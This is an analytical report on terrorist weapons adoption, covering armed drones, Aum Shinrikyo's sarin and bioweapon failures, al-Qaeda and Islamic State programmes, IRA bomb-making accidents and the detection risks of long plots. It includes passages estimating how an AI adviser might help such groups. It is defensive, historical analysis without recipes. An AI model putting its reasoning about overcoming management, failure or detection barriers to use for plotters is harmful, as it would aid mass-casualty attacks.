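A theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin partly explains why armed drones spread so quickly. As Broekaret and Clarke summarise it, violent groups tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, and available in shops. Drones have all these traits. Groups' experience of learning to use drones also helped them spread, but the theory focuses more on the product than on that experience.

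The most important advantage was that groups could buy a drone that already flew. The manufacturer had done the difficult engineering, and an industry expert told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler" could have assembled what Islamic State was asking for. The IRA's engineers had no such starting point when they tried to build an anti-aircraft missile, and neither did Aum Shinrikyo when it tried to make biological weapons.

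Groups could also keep trying after a failure, because a commercial drone of the kind the FLA uses costs several hundred dollars and a crash does not normally hurt the operator. To use invented numbers, if each trial of a new weapon has a 5 percent chance of working, a group that can afford 50 trials has a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), compared with about 10 percent for a group that can afford only two. The difference would be larger if the group learned from each failure. Aum's nerve-agent programme was far too expensive to repeat many times.

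Groups learn quickly from drone failures because the camera shows the operator where a munition fell, and the operator can adjust and try again the same day. With a biological weapon, a group might wait days to find out whether anyone had fallen ill, and might still not know what went wrong.

Groups can also practise with drones before arming them, whereas they have no comparably useful and harmless way to practise with a nerve agent. Dass found that most African groups began by using drones for filming and surveillance, which he links to the early phases of the adoption curve. According to ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, several cartels were making hundreds of drone flights a day in early 2025, mostly to watch border authorities.

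Safe havens also helped. Islamic State had workshops and training areas in the territory it controlled, and the main users in the Sahel also have territory where they can experiment. But safe havens don't explain why drones spread more than other weapons, because Islamic State also made chemical weapons in its territory and few other groups followed it.

The military use was obvious too. In the Sahel, 69 percent of the recorded incidents were attacks on fixed sites such as bases and outposts, which are dangerous to approach on foot. Many groups had seen what drones could do when governments used them against the groups' fighters, so commanders needed little persuading. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) notes that jihadists have debated weapons of mass destruction at length on religious grounds but have hardly bothered to justify drones. However, an obvious use is not enough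 by itself for a group to adopt a weapon, as the IRA's search for missiles showed.

These comparisons suggest that drones spread quickly mainly because they were finished products that groups could afford to lose while learning to use them. Expert advice could not give biological or chemical weapons either advantage. It might reduce the number of failed trials, but each failure would still be expensive and hard to interpret.

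Even a group with every advantage may not adopt armed drones. Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, controls territory and used drones to coordinate and film an attack on a US base in Kenya in January 2020. It also has links to the Houthis in Yemen, who are experienced drone users. Yet as of October 2025, Dass had found no armed drone attack by al-Shabaab. Leaders' decisions may explain some of the differences between groups. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen began using armed drones in 2023 under a leader who wanted to improve the declining group's image.

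### Why are drone attacks still rare in Western countries?

Western extremists can buy the same drones, and some have tried to use them. Paterson and Khalil (2026) found in *The ungoverned sky* that domestic extremists were including drones in attack plots and taking inspiration from the battlefield. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reports several recent plots by individuals and small cells in Europe, North America and Asia. Belgian investigators found that suspects in one case planned to use a drone in a terrorist attack, according to a Latvian security service review covered in bb.lv's *Latvia's Security Police Sounds Alarm* (2026).

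A drone is less useful to an attacker in a Western city than to an insurgent group. A group in Mali can use one to reach soldiers inside a fortified base, but the city attacker can usually reach a crowd on foot or by car. A commercial drone can also carry only a small load. International Policy Digest judged that a home-grown drone attack would probably kill far fewer people than a mass shooting or vehicle attack. Drones may appeal more to someone who wants to frighten people or attack a well-guarded politician.

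Explosives are another obstacle. Islamic State's drones mostly dropped grenades and similar munitions, which are plentiful in a war zone. A plotter in a Western country can buy the drone legally but has to obtain or make the explosive, and has nowhere safe to practise with it. Flying the drone is already easy, so advice about flying would help little.

The cartels show that a group able to attack with drones may choose not to. They have drones, explosives and experienced operators, and some regularly fly drugs as far as 30 miles into US airspace. Yet according to a US report summarised by WaterISAC, a security organisation for water utilities, there had been no known cartel drone attack inside the United States, and the cartels would probably avoid actions that would provoke American law enforcement.

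Police work may do more than Western defences to keep the number of attacks low. Many of the known cases are plots that never became attacks, and police can catch a plotter who is still looking for explosives. Western defences are probably not the main reason for the low number. In September 2026, Semafor reported a warning from experts at the Council on Foreign Relations that the gap between the drone threat and the response was still significant.

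## What stopped groups that tried to make chemical and biological weapons?

Armed groups can buy drones, but they have usually had to make chemical and biological weapons themselves. The best-documented attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, science graduates and several years with little police interference. Its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone, and its chemical weapons killed about 20 people, far fewer than it intended.

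Much of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on 25 interviews with six members or former members, some of them on death row. Prison rules limited each interview to an hour and banned recording. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, did not take part, so the account of his failures comes mainly from colleagues who may have been glad to blame him.

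### From yoga school to weapons programme

Aum began as a yoga school and had about 35 committed followers in 1986. By the end of 1989 it had around 4,000 members, and by 1995 about 10,000 in Japan alone, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could prevent the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

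In February 1990 the cult ran 25 candidates for parliament and spent about $7 million. Asahara received 1,783 votes. Rasmussen and Hafez trace Aum's pursuit of chemical weapons to this defeat, but its interest in poisons was older. In 1989, when Asahara was planning the murder of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, he asked his aides which poison was the strongest. The election seems to have moved the cult from an interest in assassination to plans for mass killing.

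Asahara's ambitions went well beyond poisons. The cult bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium, and sent members to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines. Bleek thinks the cult lost interest quickly and disregarded technical difficulties, both in its biological work and in its efforts to acquire conventional arms.

### Years of biological work without a casualty

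Endo's team began with botulinum toxin in 1990. The team produced large amounts of liquid, which members released near two American naval bases, Narita airport, parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice the releases. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It later restarted its biological work with anthrax. Neighbours of a cult building in Tokyo complained about the smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack. The anthrax does not appear to have harmed anyone either.

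Aum never found out why it had failed. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, tested the supposed toxin on mice and saw no signs of poisoning, but some of the mice died anyway, which left him unsure. Danzig and colleagues give five possible causes for the failure with botulinum and cannot say which mattered most. The cult's leaders didn't know whether Endo ever had a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Danzig and colleagues don't know either. Bleek thinks Endo probably didn't have one.

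*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* concludes that a deadly biological attack may be much harder to carry out than many people have claimed. According to Bleek, Asahara decided that the United States was exaggerating the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

### Partial success with nerve agents

The chemical programme went better, partly because Masami Tsuchiya, who ran Aum's chemical laboratory, was better suited to the job. He had a master's degree in chemistry and taught himself most of what he needed from published research. He made the nerve agent sarin and small amounts of several others.

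Danzig thinks the difference between Aum's chemical and biological programmes came partly from the fields themselves, not only from the scientists' talent. Biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", he said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas more of a chemist's knowledge is explicit, so a trained chemist can follow a recipe. A chemist can also find out quickly what he has made, while Aum's biologists remained unsure even after they had used their product. But each programme had only one main scientist, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the difficulty of the field from the ability of the person.

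Tsuchiya's success in the laboratory did not carry over to a factory. Asahara wanted to produce nerve agent on a military scale, and about 100 members helped build and run a plant to do it. They rushed the work and had a serious accident in July 1994. The 2011 first edition of Danzig's study said that the plant's methods had yielded a small amount of sarin, but after further interviews, Danzig and his coauthors concluded that the plant had never produced any.

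Aum used its laboratory supply instead. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, by Zanders, reports that the cult tried and failed to kill the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious movement. In one attempt, the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were expected to rule against the cult. The wind carried the sarin towards neighbouring buildings, where it killed eight people and injured about 200. Zanders gives seven deaths because the eighth victim died many years later.

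The Tokyo subway attack of 20 March 1995 killed 13 people. The official count of injured people is 6,252, compared with 5,500 in the Global Terrorism Database, but the official count includes most people who applied for compensation. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred had serious physical injuries, though some of those still had problems with memory and movement more than seven years later.

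Aum rushed the Tokyo attack. On 1 January 1995, Japanese newspapers reported that traces of sarin had been found near one of the cult's sites. Aum spent the next two months destroying or hiding its chemicals, and stopped Tsuchiya and others from working on weapons. In March it learned that police planned to raid it on the 22nd. Its leaders planned the subway attack on the 18th and carried it out two days later, using a hastily made batch of sarin about half as pure as the one used in Matsumoto.

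### Loyalty, rank and secrecy

Aum's leaders chose scientists from among trusted followers, taking whoever seemed closest to what they needed, whereas a company could have advertised for a bacteriologist. They put Endo in charge of a programme based on bacteria, although he had studied viruses and had left his doctoral work to join the cult. He owed his high rank mostly to his religious standing and his success at raising money. Tsuchiya, the more capable scientist, was a quiet junior member with almost no power.

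About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle did most of the important work, including the attacks. Many other members worked at the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. This kept the programme secret but cut it off from people who might have improved it. The leaders also avoided outside suppliers and had members build equipment the cult could have bought. The homemade equipment often broke down.

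Secrecy also made it harder to learn from failure. When the biological attacks had no effect, Endo blamed the equipment for releasing the material, while others blamed the bacteria. The group had no independent expert to settle the argument. Endo's rank protected him, so he kept running the programme.

Members also had reason to keep their doubts to themselves. In 1989 several leaders strangled a follower who wanted to leave after seeing the cult cover up a death. When Nakagawa became depressed after taking part in the murder of Sakamoto, his wife and their baby son, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa said the confinement had built up his trust in Asahara. A group that treats doubt this way is unlikely to get frank reports of failure, although the interviews do not show that anyone falsified a test result out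 of fear.

Asahara's impatience made these problems worse. He demanded attacks before the weapons were ready, and his aides set production targets that they couldn't meet. The group stopped work on one weapon when he lost interest or feared a raid, then moved to another. Danzig and colleagues note that switching organisms practically means starting again, so the group gained less experience than its years of biological work would suggest.

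The same hierarchy also helped Aum, because Asahara could assign money and people to a project immediately and no faction could block him. In Horowitz's terms, Aum had hardly any veto points. This made it easy to start a weapons programme, but nobody could tell Asahara that the programme was badly run.

### Was the problem knowledge or management?

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that the success of a weapons programme depends on intangible factors, such as how it is organised and managed and the social environment in which its scientists work. The article finds that these factors held back Aum and South Africa's small state programme just as they held back larger ones. In covert programmes, secrecy also stops knowledge from spreading among the people who need it.

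Her later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It argues that the greatest barrier is lack of access to specialised knowledge, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. It also argues that management matters, because scientists build up this knowledge by working together over a long period, and a programme that keeps changing its staff or goals loses part of it.

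Many of Aum's failures had a cause of each kind:

| What went wrong | Lack of knowledge | Bad management |
|---|---|---|
| The biological weapons harmed nobody | Endo had little practical experience with bacteria | Leaders chose him for his standing and kept him after he failed |
| The cult could not explain the failures | Test results were hard to interpret | Members defended their own work, and secrecy ruled out a second opinion |
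| Equipment broke down | Members had little relevant engineering experience | Leaders insisted on building what they could have bought |
| The chemical factory never worked | The cult lacked experienced industrial engineers | Asahara wanted too much too soon |
| The Tokyo batch was weak | Little, since Tsuchiya had done better before | Leaders had destroyed their stock and then ordered an attack within two days |

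A technical adviser would mainly have helped with the problems in the middle column. An adviser that the cult did not need to recruit or trust with its secrets could also have given it the second opinion it lacked, and an AI system might fill that role. But Asahara would still have had to listen, and Aum did not always defer to expertise, even from its own members, as Tsuchiya's low status shows.

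Bad management is especially damaging because it affects every stage of a project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five independent steps, each with a 40 percent chance of success. Its overall chance of success is 0.4^5, or about 1 percent. Expert advice that guaranteed success at one step would raise this only to 2.6 percent, while better management that raised the chance at every step to 70 percent would raise it to about 17 percent. Advice that was useful at every step could have the same effect, so how much expert advice helps depends on how many of the steps are technical.

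Bleek's account of the biological programme resembles the first case. He calls its failure overdetermined, because if Aum had solved one problem, several others would still have stood in its way. But he blames bungling as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, and warns that another group might be less inept. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, so his agreement with much of it is not independent confirmation.

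Ouagrham-Gormley has since applied her argument to newer technology, including AI. According to a summary of a podcast interview with her (George Mason University, 2024), even AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve. This is plausible for laboratory equipment that takes skill to operate, but less obvious for an assistant that can explain how to use it. Aum's history is not enough to determine whether the argument holds for such an assistant.

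### How close did Aum come to killing many more people?

Danzig and colleagues read the case as a warning because Aum kept returning to its weapons after accidents, arrests and failed attacks, and usually changed something before trying again. They compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which several harmless pulls of the trigger do not show whether the next one will be harmless. They believe many more people could have died if the cult had not destroyed its purer sarin a few months before the Tokyo attack, or had released the later batch more effectively.

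Nakagawa thought Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), the cult had also acquired a Russian military helicopter and meant to use it for a sarin attack in late 1995.

These possibilities are not equally convincing. Aum had already made purer sarin than it used in Tokyo, so it could have carried out a deadlier attack there by keeping that stock. The leaders destroyed it because they feared a police search, so outside pressure probably saved lives in this case, even though the police had been slow to act on earlier warnings.

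Mass production is more doubtful. The factory had never worked, and Nakagawa was guessing about a project he had taken part in. Aum would have needed experienced engineers and enough patience to let them work, and nothing in its record suggests that Asahara would have allowed this. Most of the group's bad decisions came from the same leader and the same way of choosing people, so it could not easily have stopped making them.

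Aum's biological programme was even further from success than its chemical one. A few better decisions might have given Aum a competent bacteriologist, but that person would still have had unreliable equipment and a leader who wanted immediate results. There is therefore a strong case that Aum came close to a larger chemical attack, but only a weak case that it came close to a successful biological one.

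An outsider would have found it hard to judge at the time how dangerous Aum was. Danzig and colleagues point out that someone who knew only about the search for uranium would have thought the group eccentric and basically harmless, while someone who knew only about the chemical work would have thought it formidable. Even a well-placed informant who accurately described one programme might have misled the authorities about the group as a whole.

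### Al-Qaeda's specialists

Al-Qaeda's leaders took Western warnings about these weapons more seriously than Asahara did. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the head of an allied Egyptian group, wrote in a memo that they had become aware of such weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easy the weapons were to make. A journalist later found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

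Unlike Aum, al-Qaeda looked for specialists outside its inner circle. It first worked with Abdur Rauf, a Pakistani microbiologist, who sought materials and equipment in Europe. It then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a member of Jemaah Islamiyah who had studied biological sciences in California. According to the 9/11 Commission, Sufaat spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American-led invasion ended the work later that year, and Malaysian police arrested him in December.

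Accounts differ on how far the programme got. An American presidential commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than US agencies believed before the invasion. But al-Qaeda is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon.

In Taliban-ruled Afghanistan, al-Qaeda could work without fear of the local police. The country could not supply scientists or a well-equipped university, so al-Qaeda had to recruit abroad and depended heavily on one or two of those recruits. Aum's failure can be traced to its own decisions over several years, but the war interrupted al-Qaeda's programme too early to show whether it would have succeeded.

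### What Islamic State gained from holding a city

Islamic State had advantages that neither Aum nor al-Qaeda had. When it captured Mosul in 2014, it gained a large university, industrial chemicals and trained scientists among the city's residents. UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated its crimes in Iraq, found that the group used university laboratories for its chemical programme and tested poisons on prisoners, some of whom died.

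It also had people with relevant experience, including a specialist known as Abu Malik, who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme. An American-led air strike killed him in January 2015, but the group was using mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs, by that August. The programme survived the loss of an important specialist, probably because it had other trained staff and somewhere for them to work.

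In March 2016 Islamic State fired rockets containing mustard agent at the town of Taza Khurmatu in northern Iraq. The attack injured hundreds of people but killed very few. The analyst Columb Strack, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2017, described Islamic State as the first non-state group to make a banned chemical warfare agent and combine it with a projectile, a step Aum had not taken.

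Islamic State had territory and staff, but its chemical weapons were not very deadly. A single truck bomb it set off in Baghdad in July 2016 killed about 300 people, almost certainly more than all of its chemical attacks together. The group is not known to have carried out a biological attack, although it controlled university laboratories for almost three years. It may never have seriously tried, so this is only weak evidence that biological weapons are harder to make than chemical ones.

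Islamic State's programme did not outlast its hold on Mosul. Strack found no chemical attacks outside the city after Iraqi forces cut it off from the rest of the group's territory in 2017, and concluded that the group had no replacement production site. Some of the people who had worked on the weapons presumably escaped with their knowledge. But Islamic State was losing territory everywhere by then and had more urgent uses for its remaining members, so the loss of its laboratories may be only part of the reason it did not restart the programme.

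## How often do home-made explosives and toxins fail or injure their makers?

Nobody has a reliable failure rate for home-made weapons, but the partial figures suggest that failure is common. Aum and Islamic State were large enough to carry on after a failed batch or the death of a specialist. A small cell often can't, because one accident can kill the only member who knows how to build the weapon.

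### Bomb plots in American courts

*Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) covers 110 cases from 2009 to 2024 in which federal prosecutors charged someone with planning, attempting or carrying out a terrorist bombing in the United States. The authorities foiled 80 percent of the plots before the attack began, about 11 percent succeeded, and roughly 9 percent failed for technical or operational reasons. Of the roughly 22 plots that the authorities did not stop, about ten (45 percent) failed. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 27 to 65 percent.

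The sample leaves out bomb-makers who died in their own explosions, because prosecutors can't charge them. The true failure rate may therefore be higher, although the sample also leaves out some successful suicide bombings for the same reason.

The foiled plots are weak evidence of whether the bombs would have worked. In 38 of the 110 cases, the plotters had gathered materials but had not got far enough for Benda and Doctor to tell how they meant to use the bomb. In Portland, Oregon, in 2010, a man tried to set off what he believed was a car bomb at a Christmas tree lighting ceremony. It was a fake that the FBI had supplied.

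Even a bomb that reaches its target but does not explode can be hard to classify. In 2018 Cesar Sayoc posted 16 devices to politicians and other public figures. None exploded, and the judge who sentenced him concluded that he had not meant them to. Benda and Doctor count the plot as thwarted by law enforcement, but another researcher might call it a failure or a hoax. With only about ten failures in the data, classifying a few such cases differently would noticeably change the failure rate.

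Attacks on public transport, however, show that many attackers make or obtain bombs that work. MTI (2023), a transport research institute in California, recorded 3,836 attacks on surface transport between 2004 and 2021. Attackers used bombs in 57 percent of them, and those bombings caused 63 percent of the deaths. Attacks with a bomb killed about 2.1 people on average, and attacks without one killed about 1.7. These averages don't show how many bombs failed. MTI says explosive devices have become deadlier and easier to use.

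### How many IRA members died from their own bombs?

The best long-term record comes from Northern Ireland, where Malcolm Sutton compiled an index of every death in the conflict. *Revised and Updated Extracts from Sutton's Book* (Sutton, 1994; later extended to the end of 2001) lists 103 IRA members who died in premature bomb explosions and 124 who were killed by British forces. Among loyalist paramilitaries, who fought to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, 25 were killed by their own side's bombs and 18 by British forces.

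The Independent's *Terrorists killed by their own devices* (1996) gives a higher figure for the IRA, around 120. That figure includes accidental shootings, which Sutton leaves out, so the two counts are compatible.

These accidents also killed people who had nothing to do with making the bombs. In 1970 a bomb exploded in a house in Derry, killing the three IRA men who were making it and two daughters of one of them. In August 1972 another went off too early at a customs office in Newry and killed nine people. Only three of them were IRA members, according to Magill's *The Killing Fields, 1971*.

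Accounts of the conflict agree that such deaths became rarer. The Independent reports that they happened regularly in the 1970s, that the IRA learned late in that decade to make its bombs safer to handle, and that accidents were rare by the 1990s. *Violence in Northern Ireland, 1969*, an appendix in Ulster University's CAIN archive, also describes a "learning curve", after which mainly raw recruits remained at risk.

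Sutton's summary does not divide the 103 deaths by period. *Post-Mortem* (McKeown, 2009), a separate count of deaths in the conflict, does, and its closest category is "general subversion". This covers premature explosions in which the bomb's intended target is unknown, along with deaths in bank raids and similar incidents. The right-hand columns below add up McKeown's categories to compare these deaths with the total.

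| Period | "General subversion" deaths | All deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1973 | 56 | 978 | 5.7% |
| 1974–1978 | 19 | 1,083 | 1.8% |
| 1979–1983 | 14 | 515 | 2.7% |
| 1984–1988 | 4 | 399 | 1.0% |
| 1989–1993 | 4 | 459 | 0.9% |
| 1994–1999 | 3 | 166 | 1.8% |

The share fell as well as the number, so the conflict becoming less violent does not fully explain the decline. But the steepest fall came in the mid-1970s, before the improvements that The Independent describes. The category is also a crude proxy, because it covers every armed group and all their victims, and excludes accidents where McKeown could identify the target. His classifications can differ sharply from Sutton's. He labels only 65 deaths in the whole conflict "fortuitous", a label that is supposed to cover people killed by their own premature explosions.

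### Did experience make the bomb-makers safer?

Experience probably helped, but other things changed at the same time. The IRA reorganised into smaller cells in 1976 and 1977 and planted fewer bombs in towns, so its members had fewer opportunities to blow themselves up. CAIN adds that some of the explosives it used later were easier to handle. The most careless bomb-makers may also have died early, which would have lowered the accident rate even if nobody had learned anything. Separating these explanations would require the number of deaths per bomb, which none of these counts provides.

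In the early 1970s, age and long membership evidently did not protect IRA members from their own bombs. Come Here To Me's *Incidents in Dublin during the Troubles* (2014) records that Jack McCabe was 55 and had been active in the IRA since the 1930s when a bomb killed him in a Dublin garage in December 1971. A month later Peter McNulty, aged 47, died when his bomb exploded too soon during an attack on a police station, according to CAIN. Two members who died twenty years later, while trying to bomb a military band in St Albans, near London, had little of the experience the IRA had gained by then. One was 18, and the other was 26 and had belonged to the group for less than a year.

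Experienced bomb-makers also take the risk more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bomb has a 1 percent chance of killing its maker. Someone who builds 50 bombs then has about a 40 percent chance of dying (1 − 0.99^50). If practice cuts the risk to 0.1 percent per bomb, the chance over 50 bombs falls to about 5 percent. A lone attacker who needs only one bomb can therefore accept a risk per bomb that would be too high for a group planning a long campaign.

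### What an accident does to a group

An accident can end a project by killing the skilled member, alerting the police or frightening the other members. On 6 March 1970, an explosion in a Greenwich Village townhouse in New York killed three members of the Weather Underground, an American left-wing group, who were preparing bombs for an attack on a dance at an army base. The survivors went into hiding. The group's leaders then gave up attacks intended to kill people, but the group kept using bombs against buildings for years, usually after a warning.

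On 16 August 2017, an explosion in Alcanar, on the coast of Catalonia, destroyed a house where a jihadist cell was making bombs for a much larger attack than those it later carried out. It killed two members, including Abdelbaki Es Satty, an imam and the cell's presumed leader. The police at first suspected a gas leak or a drug laboratory. The next day a surviving member drove a van into crowds on La Rambla in Barcelona, and that night five others attacked people in the resort of Cambrils with a car and knives. The cell killed 16 people in all.

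The accident ended the bomb project and probably prevented a worse attack, but the surviving members of the cell switched to methods that needed no workshop and almost no preparation. They may also have attacked sooner than planned because they expected the police to trace the house to them. A similar accident in a biological or chemical project could also lead to a simpler attack if the remaining members still wanted to kill and could get a vehicle.

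Accidents can provoke an attack. In November 1974 James McDade died when his own bomb exploded at a telephone exchange in Coventry, the first IRA member to die this way in Britain. The Independent reports that the local IRA responded to his death with the Birmingham pub bombings, which killed 21 people.

When a bomb fails without hurting its maker, the police may learn more from it than the attackers do. On 21 July 2005, two weeks after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, four men tried to repeat the attack on three Underground trains and a bus. Their bombs did not explode properly, nobody died, and the police had arrested all four men by the end of the month. On 1 May 2010, street vendors in Times Square in New York noticed smoke coming from a car containing a bomb that had failed. Two days later, the police arrested Faisal Shahzad, who had left the car there, on a plane about to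 leave for Dubai. Their arrests stopped these men from trying again, whereas an organisation like Jemaah Islamiyah could review a failed attack and make another attempt.

This limits the argument by Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues that botched attacks are part of a learning process. For lone attackers, any such learning has to happen between strangers. The attacker in Halle set out to prove that improvised weapons were viable, but his guns jammed three times. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues think the jams probably saved many lives, although the synagogue's locked door also kept him from the worshippers inside. He killed two people nearby and went to prison for life, so he could not improve his guns, but other people could study what went wrong because he had broadcast the attack online.

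### Amateur poisons

In February 2008 a man staying at a Las Vegas motel went to hospital with severe breathing problems and spent weeks unconscious. Police later found ricin, a poison from castor beans, in his room, and he had apparently poisoned himself with it. He survived, and a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for possessing the toxin. Investigators found no terrorist plot, so the case doesn't show how well he could have used the ricin against others.

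Several Americans have mailed letters containing ricin without killing anyone. In April 2013 a Mississippi man sent them to President Barack Obama, a senator and a local judge. A month later a Texas woman sent them to Obama and Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York. Neither case is a good test of whether an amateur can make a deadly poison, because the letters could serve their purpose without harming anyone. The man was trying to frame a rival, and the woman was trying to frame her husband. Mail screening also stopped some of the letters before they reached the people they were addressed to.

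Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for many years, sent them. He died before he could stand trial, and some scientists dispute the evidence. If the FBI was right, the only set of poisoned letters known to have killed several people came from a professional.

### The failures nobody hears about

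Police and reporters hear about an explosion in a house, but not about a plotter who loses heart and throws everything away. Lists of bungled attacks are even more skewed. The Washington Examiner's *The New York City attacker isn’t alone*, for example, describes five bombers who killed or badly injured only themselves. The cases are real, but the newspaper chose them because they ended that way, so the list can't show how often bombers injure themselves.

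Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often weapons projects fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 cells try to build an unfamiliar weapon. Eight carry out a successful attack, 12 have an accident or a public failure, the police arrest 20, and 60 give up unnoticed. An outsider sees only 40 cases and concludes that accidents and public failures end 30 percent of projects, when the true figure is 12 percent. But if half of the cells that gave up did so because their weapon had failed in private, 42 of the 100 failed in some way. The public record would then overstate accidents and public failures but understate the overall failure rate.

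The bias is probably larger for toxins than for explosives. A premature explosion is hard to hide, but a poison that does nothing may go unnoticed even after an attack, as Aum's biological releases did.

### Was information the missing ingredient?

Ignorance alone can seldom explain a failure. Faisal Shahzad was trained by experienced people in the Pakistani Taliban, but he then had to work alone with whatever he could buy, and his bomb failed. The two recruits who died in St Albans belonged to the IRA, which knew a great deal about bombs. Someone in the organisation presumably had the knowledge they lacked, so their deaths were more likely due to inexperience, perhaps combined with poor supervision.

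The townhouse bombers are more likely to have failed for lack of information, because they were new to explosives and had no expert to consult. But they were also in a hurry to carry out a dramatic attack, and haste could have killed them even with better instructions. The Alcanar cell was working with dangerous material in an ordinary house, and its most senior member died in the explosion, which makes it hard to tell whether he lacked information. In Halle, the quality of the guns seems to have been a bigger problem than any lack of plans.

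The London bombers said at their trial that the devices were a hoax and were never supposed to work. The jury did not believe them, but their claim shows how hard it can be to determine why a weapon failed. Even the makers may not know, which would limit how much an adviser could help them.

Fear of killing themselves must deter some people who consider making a weapon. An adviser who made the work seem manageable could remove that fear without giving them any of the skill of experienced bomb-makers, and might therefore increase the number of both attempts and accidents.

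## Does a longer weapons project make discovery more likely?

Discovery can end a weapons project that is otherwise going well. Each month of work gives neighbours, suppliers, informants and the police another chance to notice it, and each new member, purchase or test adds to the risk. Complex weapons usually require more time, people, purchases and tests than guns do, so the danger of discovery could help explain why few groups attempt them. Studies of plots broadly support this, but they suggest that who the plotters deal with matters at least as much as how long they take.

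### Secrecy against control

In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines how terrorist groups control their members and whether this control creates weaknesses that governments can exploit. Leaders and members often disagree about targets, money or how much violence to use. Leaders can control members by demanding reports, accounts and meetings, but the authorities may discover any of these. If leaders give up this control to improve secrecy, they can't be sure members are following instructions.

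A complex weapon makes this trade-off harder. A leader who sends gunmen to a target can learn the result from the news, but one who funds a laboratory has to check for months or years whether the work is progressing. These checks produce reports that outsiders can obtain, as they did with some of Islamic State's drone paperwork.

A review in Social Science Space (2015) reports that Shapiro considers the trade-off pervasive and calls al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before 2001 "the exception that proves the rule". In his view, groups can no longer work with the security and secrecy that al-Qaeda had there. Islamic State's capture of Mosul in 2014 suggests that exceptions can happen again when a group controls territory.

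### What another month costs

The detection hazard is the chance, per unit of time, that somebody discovers a project in preparation. If the monthly hazard is *h* and never changes, a project lasting *n* months stays undiscovered with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*. The hazards in this table are invented:

| Monthly hazard | Undiscovered after 2 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
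| 2% | 96% | 78% | 62% |
| 5% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 81% | 28% | 8% |

If a group faces a 5 percent risk of discovery each month, expert advice that cut its project from 24 months to 12 would raise its chance of staying undiscovered from 29 to 54 percent. This assumes that the shorter project also involves fewer risky steps. If the group had to fit the same recruiting, purchases and tests into half the time, each month would be about twice as risky, and its chance of staying undiscovered would remain close to 29 percent.

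A constant hazard is also unrealistic because a month of reading attracts less attention than a month of recruiting or testing, and because the police may look harder after an attack elsewhere or once they suspect one member.

Some groups are also more exposed to discovery than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all projects have a 10 percent chance of being discovered each month and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average monthly chance is 5.5 percent at first. After a year, the police have found most of the exposed projects, and the average among the rest is about 3.2 percent. The police would appear to be getting worse at finding projects, although no individual project had become safer.

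### How long do real plots last?

Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, tested a constant rate against real cases. He used court records and other public sources to estimate when 30 plots that ended between 11 September 2001 and June 2011 began, and measured how long each lasted before an arrest or an attempted attack. The average was 270 days, and he estimated that 95 percent of plots lasted between 33 and 750 days.

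A model with two phases, one for choosing a target and method and another for preparing the attack, fitted these plots significantly better than a model in which plots end at a constant rate (p = 0.006). In the version of the two-phase model that Kaplan chose, a plot's chance of ending within the next 30 days rises from about 2 percent at the start to about 14 percent after nine months.

These figures don't give the chance that an undetected plot will be discovered in a given period, because some of the plots ended in an attack. Of the 35 plots Kaplan first identified, 28 ended with arrests and seven with an attack or an attempt. He also excluded plots that fizzled out. Even when a plot ended in arrests, the authorities may have discovered it long before they made them.

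START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) shows how large that gap can be. It covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, with enough information on 114 to determine when they came to light. Of these, 61 came to light when the plotters first communicated their intentions, but the authorities stopped only 13 of those 61 at that stage. Another 12 reached the final step, mostly because undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the plotters to use or collect them.

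A plot can last a long time because the police have discovered it and are waiting for more evidence, so part of the rise in Kaplan's figures may reflect when the police chose to make arrests.

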